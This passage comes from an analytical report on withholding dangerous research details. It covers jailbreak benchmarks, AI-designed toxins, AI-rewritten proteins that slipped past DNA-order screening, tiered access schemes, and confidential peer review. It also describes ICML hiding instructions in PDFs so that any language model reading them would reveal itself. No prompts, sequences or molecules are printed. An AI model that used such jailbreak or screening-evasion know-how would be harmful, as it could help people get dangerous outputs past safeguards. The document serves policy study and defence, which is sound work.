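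Readers can still check some of the reasoning. Maple and colleagues admit that they accidentally tested a model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had also helped to generate one of the attacks, which might have made the model look worse than it should. Readers can calculate the largest possible effect without knowing which attack it was. Suppose the model gave unsafe answers to 40 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, and each of the eleven attacks supplied an equal share of the prompts. If the affected attack had worked every time, the other ten would have an average success rate of (11 × 0.40 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.34. Removing the attack could therefore lower the share of unsafe answers by at most six percentage points. In general, the largest possible drop is (1 − *R*) ÷ 10, where *R* is the share of unsafe answers under attack.

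MLCommons also admits that it could not reproduce some of the success rates that the original researchers reported. It suggests several causes, including newer models and different definitions of a successful jailbreak, but does not name the attacks. The original researchers therefore cannot respond, and readers of their papers do not know which numbers to doubt. MLCommons could solve this by naming each attack after retiring it from the benchmark.

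Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can ask to examine the complete records. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack programs, a useful but not fully independent check. MLCommons also consulted outside experts before publication and gave the models' developers 14 days' notice. That is far less than the 60 to 90 days Lent and colleagues recommend for a new flaw, but these attacks were already known, and nobody could have patched the copies people had downloaded. The report names no conference or journal that reviewed it.

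### What reviewers accept

Peer-reviewed venues have accepted some hacking-agent papers with public code and others with no code, prompts or explanation. The extraction paper that won an award at ICML described its full method but omitted two results. Reviewers clearly accept papers that leave details out, and they do not generally require authors to withhold any.

Much less evidence exists about papers that restrict access openly and explain why. The four such papers in Happe and Cito's audit are all preprints, including the 2024 study with the missing prompt, and none of the three 2026 studies reports an acceptance. Reviewers may dislike open restrictions, perhaps because a stated omission is easier to object to than a silent one. But the authors may also have preferred to publish quickly, or may never have submitted the work to a venue. With so few cases, the pattern could also be due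 to chance.

Published papers cannot establish how peer review affects which details authors withhold, because most venues keep rejected submissions private and final versions rarely show what changed during review. A committee may have asked authors to remove a dangerous passage or add a missing detail.

Unlike most venues, ICLR publishes rejected papers and their reviews. Someone could collect its jailbreak and hacking submissions and compare what each one withheld with whether it was accepted. The reviews would also show whether anyone had complained about the missing material. The sample would still be incomplete, since researchers with the most dangerous results have good reason to avoid a conference that makes every submission public.

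## AI-designed toxins: withheld molecules and controlled access to data

The openly restricted papers in Happe and Cito's audit were all preprints, but two leading journals have published such papers about toxins. In 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a short article about a drug-discovery model that generated thousands of poisonous molecules. In 2025 *Science* published a test of the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. Reviewers wanted details removed from the first paper, but the second paper's reviewers asked for details that its authors had left out. That request led to a permanent system for deciding who may see the withheld details.

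### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses machine learning to search for new drugs. One of its models proposes molecules and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. The company agreed to give a talk on the misuse of such models at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference, held every two years, on research that might threaten national security. Its researchers had never thought about misuse until then, although they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, according to *When All Research Is Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology.

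Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) changed a molecule-generating model to prefer toxic molecules for a conference. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, as they reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

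In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins describes how the article he co-wrote was published. *Science* rejected it early on. *Nature Machine Intelligence* then put it through several rounds of comments over many months. The authors had used data and software that anyone could get and already been careful about what they shared, but the journal and its reviewers still asked them to redact much of the detail.

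The authors state in the published version that they withheld details of their approach but made them available during peer review. The journal named its two reviewers, Gisbert Schneider and Carina Prunkl, so readers know who could examine those details. USENIX is adopting much the same arrangement for sharing withheld details with reviewers in 2027.

The redaction probably did little to stop experts, because the central idea fits in one sentence and the article had to state it. Withholding the list of molecules was more worthwhile, since the list was the finished product of the search. Even so, such a list is harder to misuse than a collection of jailbreaks, because a chemist has to make a molecule before it can harm anyone, while a jailbreak works as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot.

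### A danger that readers could not measure

Critics doubted that the molecules were as alarming as they sounded. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough known ones. This is a strong objection to the claim about new compounds, because a criminal with a laboratory would have little reason to choose an untested molecule over one whose effects are well known.

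According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, the experiment showed that someone could easily redirect a drug-discovery model to produce many candidate toxins, but it did not show that any particular candidate was toxic.

The figure of 40,000 is therefore hard to interpret. The list would contain 400 dangerous compounds if the predictions were right for one molecule in a hundred, but only four if they were right for one in ten thousand. Such models also tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data, and the unfamiliar molecules made the result so striking.

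Making the molecules would have shown whether the model's predictions were right, but it would also have created the danger in question. The authors could instead have given the list to outside toxicologists and asked how closely the molecules resembled compounds on which the model was known to work well. The reviewers may have done something similar, but readers can't tell. Withholding the list made the frightening claim impossible to check, though it didn't affect the modest one.

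The authors briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Lentzos said the work could be "a useful springboard for policy development", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. An official deciding whether to regulate drug-discovery software needs to know that someone can use it to design toxins, but doesn't need the molecules themselves.

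### Testing the software that checks DNA orders

A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids. Their order largely determines the protein's shape, which largely determines what it does. A researcher who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company checks the customer and runs the order through screening software, which mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences.

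AI design tools weaken this check because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape stays much the same. Two Microsoft researchers, chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and senior applied scientist Bruce Wittmann, discovered the problem in 2023 while preparing for an October workshop on AI and biosecurity. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they worked with the biochemist David Baker to rewrite one well-known toxin and sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, where nearly all of them passed the screening.

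Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought a copy of the study to the workshop and advised against distributing it. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that a White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

The team then widened the test, because software adjusted to catch one rewritten toxin might still miss others. It chose 72 proteins. Ten came from viruses, and the other 62 were toxins, most of them under export control or similar restrictions. The team used AI tools to produce between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each protein. The total was more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

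Because nobody made these proteins either, the researchers scored them by computer. One score measured confidence in the variant's predicted shape, and the other measured how closely that shape matched the original. Variants with high scores on both were the most likely to work, so the software most needed to catch them. Wittmann says that the tools' performance varied before the update, and that some flagged barely any of these variants. The updated software caught many more, but WBHM reports that it still missed a small fraction of the variants.

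Like the drug-discovery article, this study relies on predictions about molecules that nobody has made. The limitation matters less here because the researchers could observe directly whether the software raised an alarm and had to predict only whether an alarm was necessary. Missing a variant that would not have worked does no harm, so any detection rate depends partly on which variants the team counted as likely to work. Readers need the individual sequences and results to check that choice, but the authors restricted access to both.

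### Ten months of private repairs

Wittmann recalls that, within a week or two, a first fix let the major screening platforms catch the rewritten toxin. The team then worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, according to Horvitz's Microsoft essay *When AI Meets Biology*. It delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the updates.

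Around July 2024, the team described the flaw and the repairs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA manufacturers that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. A preprint followed in December 2024. The peer-reviewed paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

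The consortium gave the researchers a way to reach many competing companies at once, which the Megamos Crypto team lacked. They needed this because screening tools tend to share weaknesses. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that these weaknesses often come from changes in biological knowledge or problems in public databases, which affect many tools together. If the researchers had told only one manufacturer, customers could still have ordered from another with the same flaw.

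Telling the whole consortium does not protect against a company that never screens its orders. In 2024 the American government created a framework to direct research money towards companies that screen orders, but officials were rewriting it by the time the *Science* paper appeared. Microsoft was still arguing that screening is a critical point of control in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026).

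The screening fix will also become outdated. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that screening would eventually have to predict the dangers of proteins that nobody has yet created. James Diggans, a vice president at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and a co-author of the paper, wants someone to repeat the study every six months, because its design tools were already two years old at publication. Other teams could repeat it more easily if they had the original code.

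### Reviewers ask for the missing details

According to Wittmann, the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some said nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others said nobody could build defences without it.

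The authors left some sensitive details out of the manuscript and explained why, but the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of them anyway. This is the clearest example among the cases so far of reviewers refusing to take a withheld result on trust. They had more reason to insist than the reviewers at *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because the 2025 paper made numerical claims about security software used around the world, including that it now worked much better, whereas the 2022 article was a commentary that gave a warning.

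The authors reviewed the material again, asking whether publishing each item would give an attacker anything beyond what public tools already offered. Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed much the same question five years earlier. Asking it item by item allowed the authors to publish more. Tessa Alexanian, another author, says that the *Science* paper includes a lot of information missing from the preprint. Its appendix contains the original 2023 study, which McKelvey had advised the authors not to distribute.

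Peer review made this paper more open. The public got the general approach, the overall results and a chart comparing the variants' scores with the software's performance. The authors placed the rest under controlled access.

### How the access scheme works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the restricted material. Its technical lead, Alexanian, describes three tiers, each of which would help an attacker somewhat more than the one before.

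| Tier | Restricted material | What another researcher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The rewritten protein sequences | Test a different screening program |
| Second | The sequences, marked to show which ones the software flagged | Recount the detection rates and study the misses |
| Third | The complete code | Repeat the study with newer design tools |

The equivalents in the earlier chatbot study would be all the reworded questions the program tried, the same questions marked to show which ones worked, and the search program itself. Because the tiers are separate, a company can test its own screening software without receiving the code. The most sensitive entries are probably the variants in the second tier that the updated software still misses. Variants that only the old software missed are less useful to an attacker, provided that every company has installed the update.

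Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian describes the approach as "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", meaning that most people with a reasonable purpose should succeed unless the committee finds grounds to refuse. The authors borrowed this idea from how DNA companies check their customers. Applicants should have a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS refuses a request, it gives the applicant a list of reasons, which the applicant can dispute.

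Successful applicants receive the files after signing an agreement that is tailored to the material and includes a promise not to disclose it. If someone leaks the files, the agreement gives IBBIS grounds for a complaint but cannot make them secret again.

The team behind the paper gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material, distributing it and running the scheme indefinitely. Horvitz modelled this on the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford programme with a similar fund. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation will take over. The funding is an improvement on "available on request", which works only while an author keeps the files and answers email.

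The rules also allow IBBIS to release material publicly when the risk falls, though Horvitz's account mentions no fixed date. The plan for the botulinum sequence had the same weakness, but the IBBIS scheme should do better because vetted outsiders can examine the material and argue that secrecy is no longer necessary. A scheduled review every year or two would still help, since an organisation that holds secrets has little to gain from asking whether to release them.

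If the risk rises instead, IBBIS can become stricter with new applicants, but it cannot take back what earlier applicants have learned or what *Science* has published.

IBBIS is only partly the independent custodian that Paul Keim had in mind, because Alexanian, who works there, is one of the paper's authors. The other authors include Diggans, whose company's screening was among the systems first tested, and Jacob Beal of Raytheon BBN, which makes screening software. Anyone who suspects that the paper exaggerates the update's success has to apply to an organisation that employs one of its authors. Keeping the paper's authors off the committee that handles such requests would solve most of this problem.

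### Why *Science* could accept it

Horvitz argues that the scheme lets other scientists repeat and extend the work without making it easy to misuse. He writes that, as far as the team knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information before. Medical journals have long published studies whose patient records only approved researchers can see. Journals had mostly used controlled access to protect the people in the data, so using it to protect the public from the results was new.

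The editors of *Science* wanted an access system in 2012, but officials could not build one in time for the influenza papers. In 2025 the authors brought the editors a working proposal, with an organisation to run it and money to pay for it, which made agreement much easier. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, American policy in 2012 also offered only two options for government-funded research, open publication or classification, unless officials invoked export controls. That policy limited what the government could impose, but authors and a journal could still agree on restrictions themselves.

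### Does controlled access favour the well connected?

A professor at a famous university can easily satisfy the IBBIS requirements. An independent researcher, such as the one who wrote *ADVERSA*, has to explain the missing affiliation, and a scientist at a small institute may find that nobody on the committee has heard of the institute. Well-connected people also learned about the flaw much earlier. Trusted officials saw the first study in 2023, and members of the industry consortium learned of the repairs five months before the preprint appeared.

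The promise of secrecy also makes criticism harder. If an approved researcher finds that the software caught fewer dangerous variants than the paper reports, they may be able to publish the corrected number but not the sequences that prove it. Readers would then have to choose between two claims they cannot check, or apply for access themselves.

The scheme may also favour well-connected authors. Microsoft's researchers could spend more than a year on the problem, consult the White House and help endow an archive. Few university laboratories could do the same. According to a RAND working paper, many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose dangerous biological findings. If journals begin to expect such an arrangement, someone will have to offer it to authors who cannot pay.

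Alexanian answers that access should not be hard to get. Applicants start with a presumption in their favour, an affiliation is not strictly necessary, and IBBIS must give reasons for a refusal. She also wants people who fail to get access to tell the organisers why. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives another argument for vetting users in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Managed access keeps out some malicious people and also provides a basis for overseeing the users who are admitted.

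This is a good answer compared with leaving the decision to the authors, because connections matter even more when authors share material as a personal favour, and they can refuse without explanation. The complaint is still valid if the alternative is full publication, since some honest researchers will not apply and others will have to wait for a committee's decision. Written rules also cannot show how the committee behaves. IBBIS could publish the number of requests, approvals and refusals each year, along with the applicants' countries and types of institution and the time each decision took. These figures would reveal nothing dangerous and would show whether the committee applies the presumption in applicants' favour.

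### Proposals since the *Science* paper

When the paper came out, Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to other researchers about sorting their own material into tiers. She hoped these arrangements would be quicker to set up. Wittmann hoped so too, since later teams would have an example to follow.

The proposals that followed in early 2026 mostly concern access to tools and data before anyone writes a paper. NTI's framework, published in January, would tier access to biological AI tools by risk. In February, *Science* published *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), which calls on governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models more dangerous. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reconsider the restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals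 as complementary answers to the question of who should be able to use such technology.

How much data to restrict is still unsettled. Yassif, writing for NTI, supports tiers but leaves open whether controls should cover only data about human pathogens or something broader. If funders restrict a dataset, journals will receive papers that rely on data most readers cannot see, and editors will need a policy for them. Until now, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors handling risky virus research have almost always chosen full publication, often with an editorial explaining the work's value.

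Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, tested an alternative that needs no committee. They wanted to share chemical data without helping people train models that predict dangerous compounds. Leaving out the sensitive entries did not work, because a model could extrapolate from the rest, so they added random errors to the molecular structures in the sensitive region. Models trained on the altered data made less consistent predictions there and underestimated how strongly structure affected the result.

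This finding should concern anyone who withholds a list of molecules but publishes the data around it. Adding errors to the data, though, would also worsen predictions for toxicologists trying to protect people from the same compounds. Authors would need to say clearly where they had altered the data, or other scientists might spend months on a false result.

Machine-learning venues have continued to publish openly. Two months after the *Science* paper, a NeurIPS workshop on biosecurity made all 38 of its accepted papers available on a public website, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025). One of the six chosen for oral presentation described jailbreak attacks on models that generate DNA. Some authors may have removed dangerous details before submitting, and most of the papers were about defences or measurement. But authors who find a journal's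 conditions too slow or too strict can still take similar work to a venue with much looser requirements.

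## Whether a conference can review restricted material in confidence

*Science* needed only a handful of reviewers for the toxin paper, and an outside organisation now holds the restricted data. ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, many of whom served because they had submitted papers. USENIX now asks authors to show withheld artifacts to reviewers in confidence, and four researchers at Oxford have proposed a stricter system for NeurIPS. Both depend on people keeping secrets, and two recent incidents at machine-learning conferences give some idea of how far organisers can rely on this.

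### Three tiers of disclosure

AI companies often publish reassuring claims about their most capable models, such as that a model gives too little help with biological weapons to cross a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough for release. They often withhold the test questions and scoring rules behind these claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion", because claims that may shape government policy come with only a summary statistic, while researchers routinely share the code and data for a result about image recognition.

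Under the proposal, NeurIPS would require authors to list every such claim in an inventory. For each claim, authors would state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or as a live service, which safeguards were running and how uncertain the result is. They would also choose a disclosure tier and justify that choice.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
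|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
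| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can check it | Background only, never a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

The best idea here is that authors may put a claim in the restricted tier but cannot then use it as evidence. If a paper's main result depends on a restricted claim, NeurIPS would not accept the paper as an empirical paper on safety.

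Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented submission. Its authors claim that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. The panel reads the prompts and scores in private and finds that the automated judge disagreed with human markers on about 8 per cent of a 200-prompt sample. The authors' conclusion did not allow for this disagreement, and readers of an ordinary redacted paper could not have discovered it. The panel publishes this caveat without the prompts.

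### Who would read the files

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would be academics without recent funding from a leading AI company, staff of government AI safety institutes, or researchers from independent AI model evaluators such as METR. Members could not review a submission by anyone with whom they had written a paper in the past five years.

Panel members would read the files on a secure system run by an outside host, which would log every access and forbid local copies. NeurIPS would choose the host by subject, so a claim about hacking might go to METR and one about pathogens to an institute with biologists. The host would know the authors' names but remove them from what the panel sees to keep the review anonymous. The paper would appear with a public statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence was adequate.

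Vishwarupe and colleagues are inconsistent about who writes this statement. In one appendix, the NeurIPS panel examines the files and writes it. In another, the host's own panel does both, and the NeurIPS panel only checks the statement for consistency. The second version would spread the work among more organisations, but Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that hosts might apply different standards. NeurIPS would have to choose one version before asking anyone to hand over dangerous files, because authors will want to know who can open them.

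The scheme would also start small. In the first year NeurIPS would only add questions to its checklist, and in the second it would try confidential review on at most five papers, each taking 40 to 60 hours of panel time. If more authors applied, NeurIPS would keep the full panel for the claims with the greatest consequences and send the others to a single expert or directly to a host. That is a sensible size for a trial, though ordinary reviewers would still have to handle most of the restricted papers.

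### Five objections

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that some safety information is too dangerous to release. They reply that only the public tier requires release, and that medical ethics boards and classified peer review already examine sensitive material privately. Private review works for anything a panel can safely read. For the rest, they would weaken the safety claim, so the most dangerous tests would give the public the least reassurance. That is uncomfortable for a company but reasonable for everybody else, since nobody independent has checked the result.

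Two further objections are that the companies can publish without NeurIPS and that strict rules might drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review and that regulators give peer-reviewed findings more weight, but their main example suggests otherwise. When Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the evidence appeared in company reports and in evaluations by a British government institute and a research centre. A rule for NeurIPS papers would have changed none of those documents. The reply is more convincing for university researchers, who need peer-reviewed publications for their careers.

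Another objection is that repeating a test in a laboratory provides little evidence about a model in public use, where people behave differently and the model may too. The authors propose that every paper state the conditions of its test. This would let readers see how those conditions differ from public use, which is probably as much as a conference can do.

The last objection is that companies might gain influence over the panel, or that somebody might leak the files. Fixed terms, limits on funding and compulsory recusal are good answers to the concern about influence. The answers on leaks are weaker, because a log can identify everyone who opened a file but not who photographed the screen, and a list of jailbreak prompts is short enough to photograph. Keeping the number of readers small protects the files better than logging does.

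### Applying the tiers to attack papers

The proposal addresses claims that a model is safe and fits attack papers unevenly. A jailbreak paper that reports only a success rate would probably fall outside the rules, because Vishwarupe and colleagues exclude measurements not used to argue for a decision. If its authors concluded that the company's safeguards were inadequate, the rules might apply. The rules would seem to cover a paper on a hacking agent whatever its results, because they include any paper that tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. NeurIPS would need a simpler trigger for attack papers, such as whether the authors are withholding anything.

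Attack claims are also easier to verify than safety claims. A reviewer only needs to see a chatbot broken once to believe that it can be done, but to believe that a model won't help with a weapon, the reviewer has to trust that the testers asked the right questions and tried hard enough. For most jailbreaks, a panel could confirm in an afternoon that the attack can work and spend the rest of its time on the success rate.

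The restricted tier would need more care, because readers who discount an unverified attack may ignore a real danger, while discounting an unverified claim that a model is safe usually leads at worst to unnecessary caution. As with the botulinum warning, people may need to act before anyone else has tested the claim. An attack paper whose evidence nobody can examine should therefore carry a clear label saying so, and its authors should send the details to whoever can act on them.

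When researchers properly warn a company about an attack, the company may fix the flaw before the panel can test it. Both attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working before most readers could repeat them. The panel would then need either the old version of the chatbot, which only the company can provide, or complete records of the original replies. After the fix, much of the material could move from the controlled tier to the public one.

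### Rerunning 40 prompts out of 200

Suppose an attack paper reports that 144 of 200 withheld prompts, or 72 per cent, got a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse. The reviewers choose 40 of the prompts at random, instead of asking for all 200, and run them again. Of these, 29 succeed, or 72.5 per cent.

The close match is partly luck, because another 40 prompts could easily have given 26 successes or 32. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

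(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.725 and *n* = 40, the formula gives a range of about 57 to 84 per cent. It treats the 40 as a sample from a very large collection, but they are a fifth of the whole list. Correcting for this narrows the range only slightly, to about 59 to 83 per cent.

This is good evidence that the attack exists and usually works on these prompts. If the true success rate were 50 per cent, reviewers would see 29 or more successes only about three times in a thousand. Invented results would almost certainly fail the check. But the check cannot distinguish 72 per cent from 65 per cent, so it would not support a claim that this attack beats an earlier one by seven points. Even rerunning all 200 prompts would only narrow the estimated success rate on similar prompts to about 65 to 78 per cent.

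Reviewers also cannot tell from the sample how the authors chose the 200 prompts. If they tried 2,000 and kept the most successful tenth, a random 40 from the list would still match the reported success rate. Reviewers would need the record of discarded prompts to detect this selection. The 200 might also be 20 ideas, each with ten slightly different wordings, and the result would then have much less evidence behind it than it appears to. A reviewer who read 40 prompts might notice the repetition but could not measure it precisely.

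The rerun would miss some mistakes because the reviewers would repeat them. If they use the authors' scoring program and it is too lenient, they will get the same inflated figure. At an error rate of 8 per cent, as in the invented NeurIPS submission, 16 of the 200 verdicts would be wrong. If all 16 wrongly counted the attack as a success, the real success rate would be 64 per cent. Reviewers should read the 40 replies themselves and ask the chatbot the same questions in plain words, since it may answer some of them without a jailbreak.

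Reviewers should also compare the results prompt by prompt. The authors' records might show the same total, 29 successes among the same 40 prompts, but with different prompts succeeding. That would suggest that success depends heavily on chance and that the number of attempts matters a great deal. If the authors allowed five attempts per prompt, the reviewers must allow five too.

The authors have to finalize the complete list of 200 prompts before anyone draws the sample, or they could replace any weak prompts that were drawn. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, as the car-key researchers did with their paper, and the reviewers could then pick 40 numbers between 1 and 200. The other 160 prompts never have to leave the authors' computers, which limits the damage if a reviewer is careless. Still, 40 working jailbreaks would be enough for most people who wanted to misuse one.

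### The OpenReview leak

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR run their peer review on a website called OpenReview. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug let outsiders find the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the names for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45 per cent of the total, and they were circulating online. The next day, ICLR found that one person had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

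Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and some authors and reviewers tried to collude. ICLR froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and restored the reviews to their state before the discussion began. It had to go back that far because, according to ICLR's later retrospective, the flaw had existed for three weeks before names were collected in bulk.

NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* says the incident exposed identities "across many conferences", and ACL also reported unauthorised access to the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. These accounts describe leaked names, but none reports a leak of confidential papers, reviews or code. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), a software vendor's blog post, quotes OpenReview as attributing the leak to a profile search that returned identities without checking who had made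 the request. The vendor infers that no hidden submission text leaked, which is plausible for a fault in a profile search, but the vendor is an outsider.

The leak shows that one programming mistake can remove a basic protection from many conferences at once, and that weeks can pass before the organisers hear of it. It does not show that conferences lose the files authors give them, but the names alone would help someone who wanted restricted material, because they reveal whom to bribe or hack. People offered reviewers money to change a score, and a working attack on a popular product could be worth far more.

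The most worrying part for restricted research is that a conference cannot take back a list of prompts once people have read it, whereas ICLR could restore old scores because it had kept copies. USENIX uses different software, HotCRP, so this bug could not have exposed its reviewers, but HotCRP could have bugs of its own.

### Reviewers who broke ICML's rules

ICML's problem in 2026 was the conduct of its reviewers. The conference had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it. The permissive policy let reviewers upload a submission to a "privacy-compliant" model for help in understanding it, but not ask the model to judge it. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy did not have to follow the conservative one.

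To test compliance, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the test caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were serving in return for the right to submit papers, and ICML desk-rejected their 497 submissions without waiting for a verdict on their quality.

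The true number of violations was surely higher. The hidden instructions mostly caught people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the output straight into their review, and some models ignored them. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference, leaving out everyone the organisers had already caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5 per cent) admitted using a language model.

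Each flagged review is strong evidence that somebody gave a confidential paper to a language model. The 22.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because it would also include any reviewer who only asked a model to polish their own sentences and never uploaded the paper. The people who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't.

ICML's main-track papers received about four reviews each, and the trap flagged about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the conservative policy. If reviewers behave independently, the chance that at least one of four would trigger it is 1 − 0.985⁴, or about 6 per cent. The same calculation with the survey's 22.5 per cent gives 64 per cent. The chance that a paper reached a language model against the rules probably lies between these figures, because the trap misses careful offenders and the survey includes people who never shared the paper. Even 6 per cent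 would be a high risk for a file that could cause serious harm.

However, sending a paper to a language model is not the same as publishing it. If the model runs on the reviewer's own computer, nobody else receives the paper, and a commercial service may delete it soon afterwards. If the paper contains jailbreak prompts, the company that receives them may be one the authors have already warned. An exploit for another company's unpatched software is more serious, because the model provider would then hold it on its servers without the authors' knowledge.

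The ICML reviewers also broke a rule about how to write reviews, and some may have thought this was harmless. They might be more careful with a file marked as dangerous. But those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload and lack of time, which a warning label would not change.

Banning reviewers from using language models would at least have little effect on restricted papers' chances of acceptance. Kim and colleagues report that the organisers randomly moved some papers from the permissive to the conservative policy and accepted 27.0 per cent of them, compared with 26.5 per cent of the papers that stayed. Some respondents suggested a better safeguard, in which the conference provides its own approved model and logs how reviewers use it. Reviewers could then get help with a restricted file without sending it anywhere else.

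### What authors reveal themselves

A conference can discipline its reviewers, but it usually lets authors disclose their own work during review. USENIX allows them to give talks, post preprints and tell the public about vulnerabilities. It has good reasons for this, since users may need an urgent warning and another team may be about to publish. But if an author shows a withheld prompt on a slide, the reviewers' confidentiality no longer protects it.

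Some conferences have published submissions during review. ICLR's 2026 papers were open to public comment during that period, which let one person name reviewers on 600 of them. For 2027, ICLR will wait until after its decisions to publish submissions, but this only delays the disclosure of anything authors put in the text.

Authors can also publish a secret without noticing. Most people who post a preprint on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, also upload the source files used to produce the PDF. Help Net Security (2026) describes an RWTH Aachen University study of 2.7 million of these uploads. In 88 per cent, the researchers found material that did not affect the finished paper and that the authors had never meant to distribute, including old drafts, complete editing histories and comments between co-authors. The researchers found passwords in 82 submissions.

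Authors usually remove a paragraph temporarily by marking it as a comment. The paragraph disappears from the PDF but stays in the source file, where anyone can read it, so an author who redacts a prompt this way still publishes it. Papers from leading security conferences leaked more than other papers on average, and only 70 of nearly 2,000 leaked nothing. The article doesn't count withheld attack details among the leaks, so it doesn't show how often this has undone a redaction. Authors can easily prevent the problem by building the public version from a new file that never contained the secret.

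### Leaving the files with a custodian

An outside custodian would avoid several of these problems. Under the NeurIPS proposal, the ordinary reviewers would judge the paper without seeing the dangerous files, and a panel of at most seven would examine the files on the host's system. Far fewer people would have access, and investigators could start from the log after a leak. OpenReview's bugs would expose less, provided the panel's names and files stayed off the site.

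But a custodian has its own interests. Many of the proposed hosts are government institutes, and researchers may hesitate to give a government an attack that still works, much as Davida distrusted review by the NSA. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem but may depend on grants or on good relations with AI companies. Authors should at least be able to refuse a host. Vishwarupe and colleagues let them request another within seven days if they can show a conflict of interest or a practical obstacle, such as export controls, which applied to the influenza papers.

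A custodian can also go on sharing the files after the conference has finished with them. IBBIS does this for the toxin data, but the NeurIPS proposal is much vaguer about it because it concentrates on the review period. The public summary in the invented submission includes a promise of access for qualified researchers "via [procedure]", with the procedure left blank. Without a procedure, the panel's statement would be the last independent check, and readers who doubted it would have no way to get access to the files.

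Neither arrangement binds the authors, who can still post everything themselves. A custodian also isn't worth the trouble for every paper. If a company can block 200 prompts within a few weeks, letting assigned reviewers test 40 of them is a modest risk, and the prompts may be useless before the conference. An exploit that will work for years should go to a host with a small panel, or stay with the authors until someone fixes the flaw.
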